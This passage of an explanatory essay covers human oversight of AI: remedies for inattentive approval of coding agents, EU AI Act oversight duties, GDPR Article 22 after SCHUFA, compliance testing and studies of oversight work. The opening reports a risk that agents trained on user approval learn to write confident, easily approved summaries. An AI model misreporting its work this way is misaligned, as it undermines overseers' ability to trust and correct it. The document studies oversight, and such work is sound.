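Mitchell and colleagues would rather make people better able to oversee agents. They warn that the way developers train agents could worsen the overseer's loss of attention and skill. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, they may train an agent to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. Tired users would then approve even more, and the next version would learn from those approvals. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a risk and do not show that it has happened to a particular coding agent.

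Their remedies fall into six groups, which could work as follows for a programmer:

| Group | Possible use with a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Before a risky step, she states what assumption her approval depends on. |
| Decision design | The agent completes a unit of work and shows her all the changes together. |
| Behavioural monitoring | Her employer checks whether her reviews get shorter while the work gets more complex. |
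| Training and exercises | She regularly writes code without the agent. |
| Workload and scheduling | She takes enforced breaks, and colleagues share the supervision of long tasks. |
| Role design | Someone who does not benefit from finishing the task reviews the riskiest actions. |

The two responses overlap because the second group includes fewer, larger decisions. Mitchell and colleagues differ from Anthropic mainly in arguing that changing the software is not enough. An employer who rewards programmers for the amount of code they produce will discourage careful review, however the interface is designed.

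Mitchell and colleagues did not test these remedies on coding agents. Most of the evidence for them comes from other kinds of work, where results have been mixed. In the heart-sound experiment, recording an answer before seeing the AI's did not protect people when the AI failed. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could misuse.

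The survey by Wu and colleagues gives some support to showing programmers the changes an agent has made. Developers who inspected these changes line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands, or access to secret files, without close review, though they may have been more careful people anyway. Warning programmers about the dangers looks less promising. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

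Anthropic's experiment suggests how much rest could help. If breaks kept programmers at the testers' early detection rate of 17%, instead of about 5%, they would stop between one and two of the ten dangerous commands in the imaginary 1,000. That is more than a threefold improvement, but something else would still have to catch more than eight of the ten.

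## The human oversight duty in the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many that affect hiring, education, credit, public services and medicine. The oversight duties fall on both the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

### What an overseer must be able to do

The current text of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the act's other requirements. The provider must enable overseers to do five things, which the table applies to a recruiter whose program ranks job applicants.

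| The overseer must be able to | In the recruiter's case |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults | She knows that it reads foreign qualifications badly, and notices if it starts ranking everyone who has them low. |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may accept a ranking just because the program produced it. |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 80 is a position among the applicants and not an 80% chance of doing the job well. |
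| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can interview someone the program ranked last. |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | She can halt the ranking without losing any applications. |

The provider has to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a riskier or more autonomous system needs more oversight. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The list doesn't require the recruiter to approve each ranking, so Baum and Laux read Article 14 as calling for a switch, meaning a person who is ready and able to step in.

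For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4% of false matches. But the same resemblance may mislead both people, and the figure could then be as high as 20%.

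The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest, as it did in Detroit, so the exemption may remove the second check where a mistake would be most serious.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Otherwise it can organise its staff as it likes. The recruiter depends on both parties, because a working override button does not give her authority if her manager reprimands her for using it.

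### When the duties apply

Neither duty applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards that would help providers comply were late. The new dates are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms them:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring.
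- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using a recruitment program released in early 2027 without meeting either duty. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

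The amendments left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but weakened a more general duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### Credit scores and the search for a human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which predates the AI Act, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing". A literal reading would let a bank avoid this rule by having an employee make the final decision on each loan.

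In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice counted producing a credit score as an automated decision. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the test is whether the final decision rests decisively on the score. If it does, Article 22 of the GDPR can apply even when the person at the bank has real power to decide otherwise.

Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, after an employee has opened each file. On the literal reading, a court would look at the employee's step and find that a human was involved. After SCHUFA, the court would also ask how far the score, produced earlier by the scoring company's program, had determined the refusal. The 97% refusal rate alone would not answer this, because the employee might have refused the same people after checking their incomes herself.

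| Rule | What matters | Where to look for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, read literally | Whether a person took part in the decision | At the final decision |
| Article 22 after SCHUFA | Whether an automated score in effect settled it | From the scoring onwards |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Whether people can effectively oversee the system | Around the system throughout its use |

Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared overseer under Article 14 may protect people better than the employee whom Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require, since that employee might approve everything. This is a fair criticism of Article 22's wording, but the SCHUFA judgment had already made it harder to rely on an employee's mere presence.

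Complying with Article 14 of the AI Act may not satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. EU data protection authorities suggested in a joint opinion on the draft AI Act that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier disagree, because a bank could train its overseers, warn them about automation bias and still base its lending decisions decisively on a credit score. Their view fits the judgment better. The two rules also protect people differently, since Article 22 gives a right to the person refused a loan, while Article 14 is meant to make the whole system less risky.

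### A duty to be aware of a bias

To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. They doubt that the provider is the right party to bear this duty, because the deployer controls many of the bias's causes, such as tiredness, heavy workloads and poor training. They would therefore read the "necessary" training and support in Article 26 as including measures against the bias.

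They also fear that providers will put a warning in the manual and consider the duty done. In their view, effective oversight requires measures that work. Awareness alone may not be enough, since the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of problems with agents did not review the agents' actions more closely.

Article 14 does not mention the opposite error, rejecting good advice because a machine gave it. A provider could reduce its legal risk by designing the recruitment program so that overseers distrust it. The employer would then miss good candidates, who would not get the interviews they deserved.

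Proving a breach would be difficult, because awareness is a state of mind and one can rarely tell from a single decision that bias caused it. Re-enacting the work as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the working conditions, including records of how long each decision took. If a log showed that a recruiter had accepted 200 rankings at four seconds each, an expert could reasonably doubt that she had read the applications, although the log would not show which rankings were wrong.

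A provider may also avoid Article 14 entirely by judging that its system poses no significant risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". A provider can therefore rely on human review to avoid the rules meant to make that review effective, even though automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow the system. No authority checks the provider's judgement before the system goes on sale.

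### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways of checking compliance. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the recruiter has had training, has been told about automation bias and has a stop button. This check takes few resources, but the recruiter could pass every item and still miss most of the program's errors.

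The alternative is to have overseers work with the system for a set time and measure whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly. This gives direct evidence of effectiveness, but it needs people trained in running experiments. The result may not carry over to another workplace, and the deployer may have to repeat the test when the software or the staff change.

A precise result also requires many cases. If an employer plants 20 wrong rankings and the recruiter catches 16, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If she catches 160 out of 200, the range narrows to between 74% and 85%. But if only one ranking in 50 is wrong, she would have to review 10,000 rankings to see 200 errors. The employer could plant errors more frequently, but she would then probably be more alert than in her normal work.

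Some errors have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a recruitment program whose provider calls it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The program selects four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such figures, so an overseer who applied the provider's rule perfectly could still reach a different answer from a court.

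Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. That would save money, but it would miss recruiters who pass the checklist easily and detect very little. A short test with planted errors would better identify which workplaces need a full experiment.

### Professionals with a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment on this kind of oversight. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) studied lending and hiring decisions by 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received recommendations from a generic AI that discriminated, and others from an AI programmed to be fair.

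Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and that their oversight did not prevent the generic one from discriminating. Replacing it with the fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices, though their own biases still affected the results.

It is less clear how much the AI's advice influenced the overseers. Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference summary that the overseers followed it in 55% of cases, while the EU Policy Lab (2024), which is part of the research centre, wrote that they "largely ignored AI advice". Both statements may be true, because someone choosing between two applicants would agree with the AI about half the time even if they ignored it completely. If the overseers did ignore the advice, they failed mainly because they did not correct for discrimination, and warning them about automation bias would have helped little.

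Discrimination is also hard to see in individual cases. A recruiter who reads one rejected woman's application cannot tell whether the program would have accepted a man with the same record. Gaube and colleagues give fairness between groups as an example of something to monitor over many decisions. A company could do this by comparing the groups' selection rates every month.

In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the European Commission concludes that overseers need guidance on when to override. Yet none of the five abilities in Article 14 concerns what the overseer wants to achieve, although Sterz and colleagues match several of them to their conditions of power, understanding and self-control. Article 26 does not directly mention the overseer's aims either, though an employer could provide "support" by making clear that recruiters may reject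 a convenient recommendation if it is unfair.

### Making oversight a job people can do

Two studies of oversight in universities suggest what such support might involve. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, four groups of three people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science checked an AI's grading of student tests. Each person had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. The groups then discussed what they had needed and designed better interfaces on paper.

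Many participants tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes, focus on borderline grades, or pick tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark. The first two approaches could help them spend their limited time on likely errors. The third might keep them motivated, but there is no reason to expect the AI's errors to be in the enjoyable tests.

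The participants wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI reached its grades, contribute meaningfully and have contact with other overseers. The study turned these wishes into twelve design considerations.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight tutors on a statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises. Each tutor reviewed at least five of these conversations a week and commented on the assistant's behaviour. They could not correct past conversations, so their comments could only improve later ones. The tutors found the work repetitive and did not know whether their comments changed anything.

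In week nine the researchers introduced a new interface. Tutors could now choose which conversations to review, share interesting ones with colleagues and message students. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to change the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints.

Tutors liked choosing conversations, and sharing them created "a sense of community". In questionnaires, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes. But they still could not tell whether their comments mattered, and they disagreed about how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed having criticised opposite things in different conversations.

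With eight tutors, the study is too small to establish how common these reactions are, and it focused on the tutors' experience of the work rather than how many errors they caught. It does suggest a limit to what a provider can achieve through design. The researchers changed the assistant in response to comments only once in three months, and no filter or message button could show tutors results that their work had not produced. In a company, the deployer would have to make sure that someone acts on overseers' reports and tells the overseers what changed.

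### Should the wording be stricter?

There are good arguments for the act's flexible wording. A person supervising a self-driving car must stay alert for hours, while a recruiter needs time and an understanding of discrimination, so a single detailed list of measures would suit neither. Research on automation bias is still developing, and technical standards are easier to update than legislation. Laux and Ruschemeier want those standards to refer to the current state of research, so that providers have to keep up with it. A small firm can also choose measures it can afford. And because the law requires effective oversight, a court can look beyond a company's paperwork and examine whether the oversight worked.

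The same flexibility can mean that the duty requires almost nothing. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, nearly any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its choices afterwards as the best available. Green's objection that human review can make faulty programs look acceptable would then apply to the act itself. The vagueness may also hurt small firms, which cannot afford a compliance department to interpret the duty and may therefore avoid useful systems.

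An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the act should require tests of human oversight. It notes that oversight can work, citing British child-welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. But it describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard a poor algorithm's recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

Requiring tests would answer the strongest objection to the current wording without dictating how each organisation arranges its oversight. The provider could run a full experiment with typical users before selling the system, and each deployer could run a smaller check with its own staff. Planting twenty errors would be enough to identify a recruiter who catches only two, though not to distinguish a good overseer from an excellent one.
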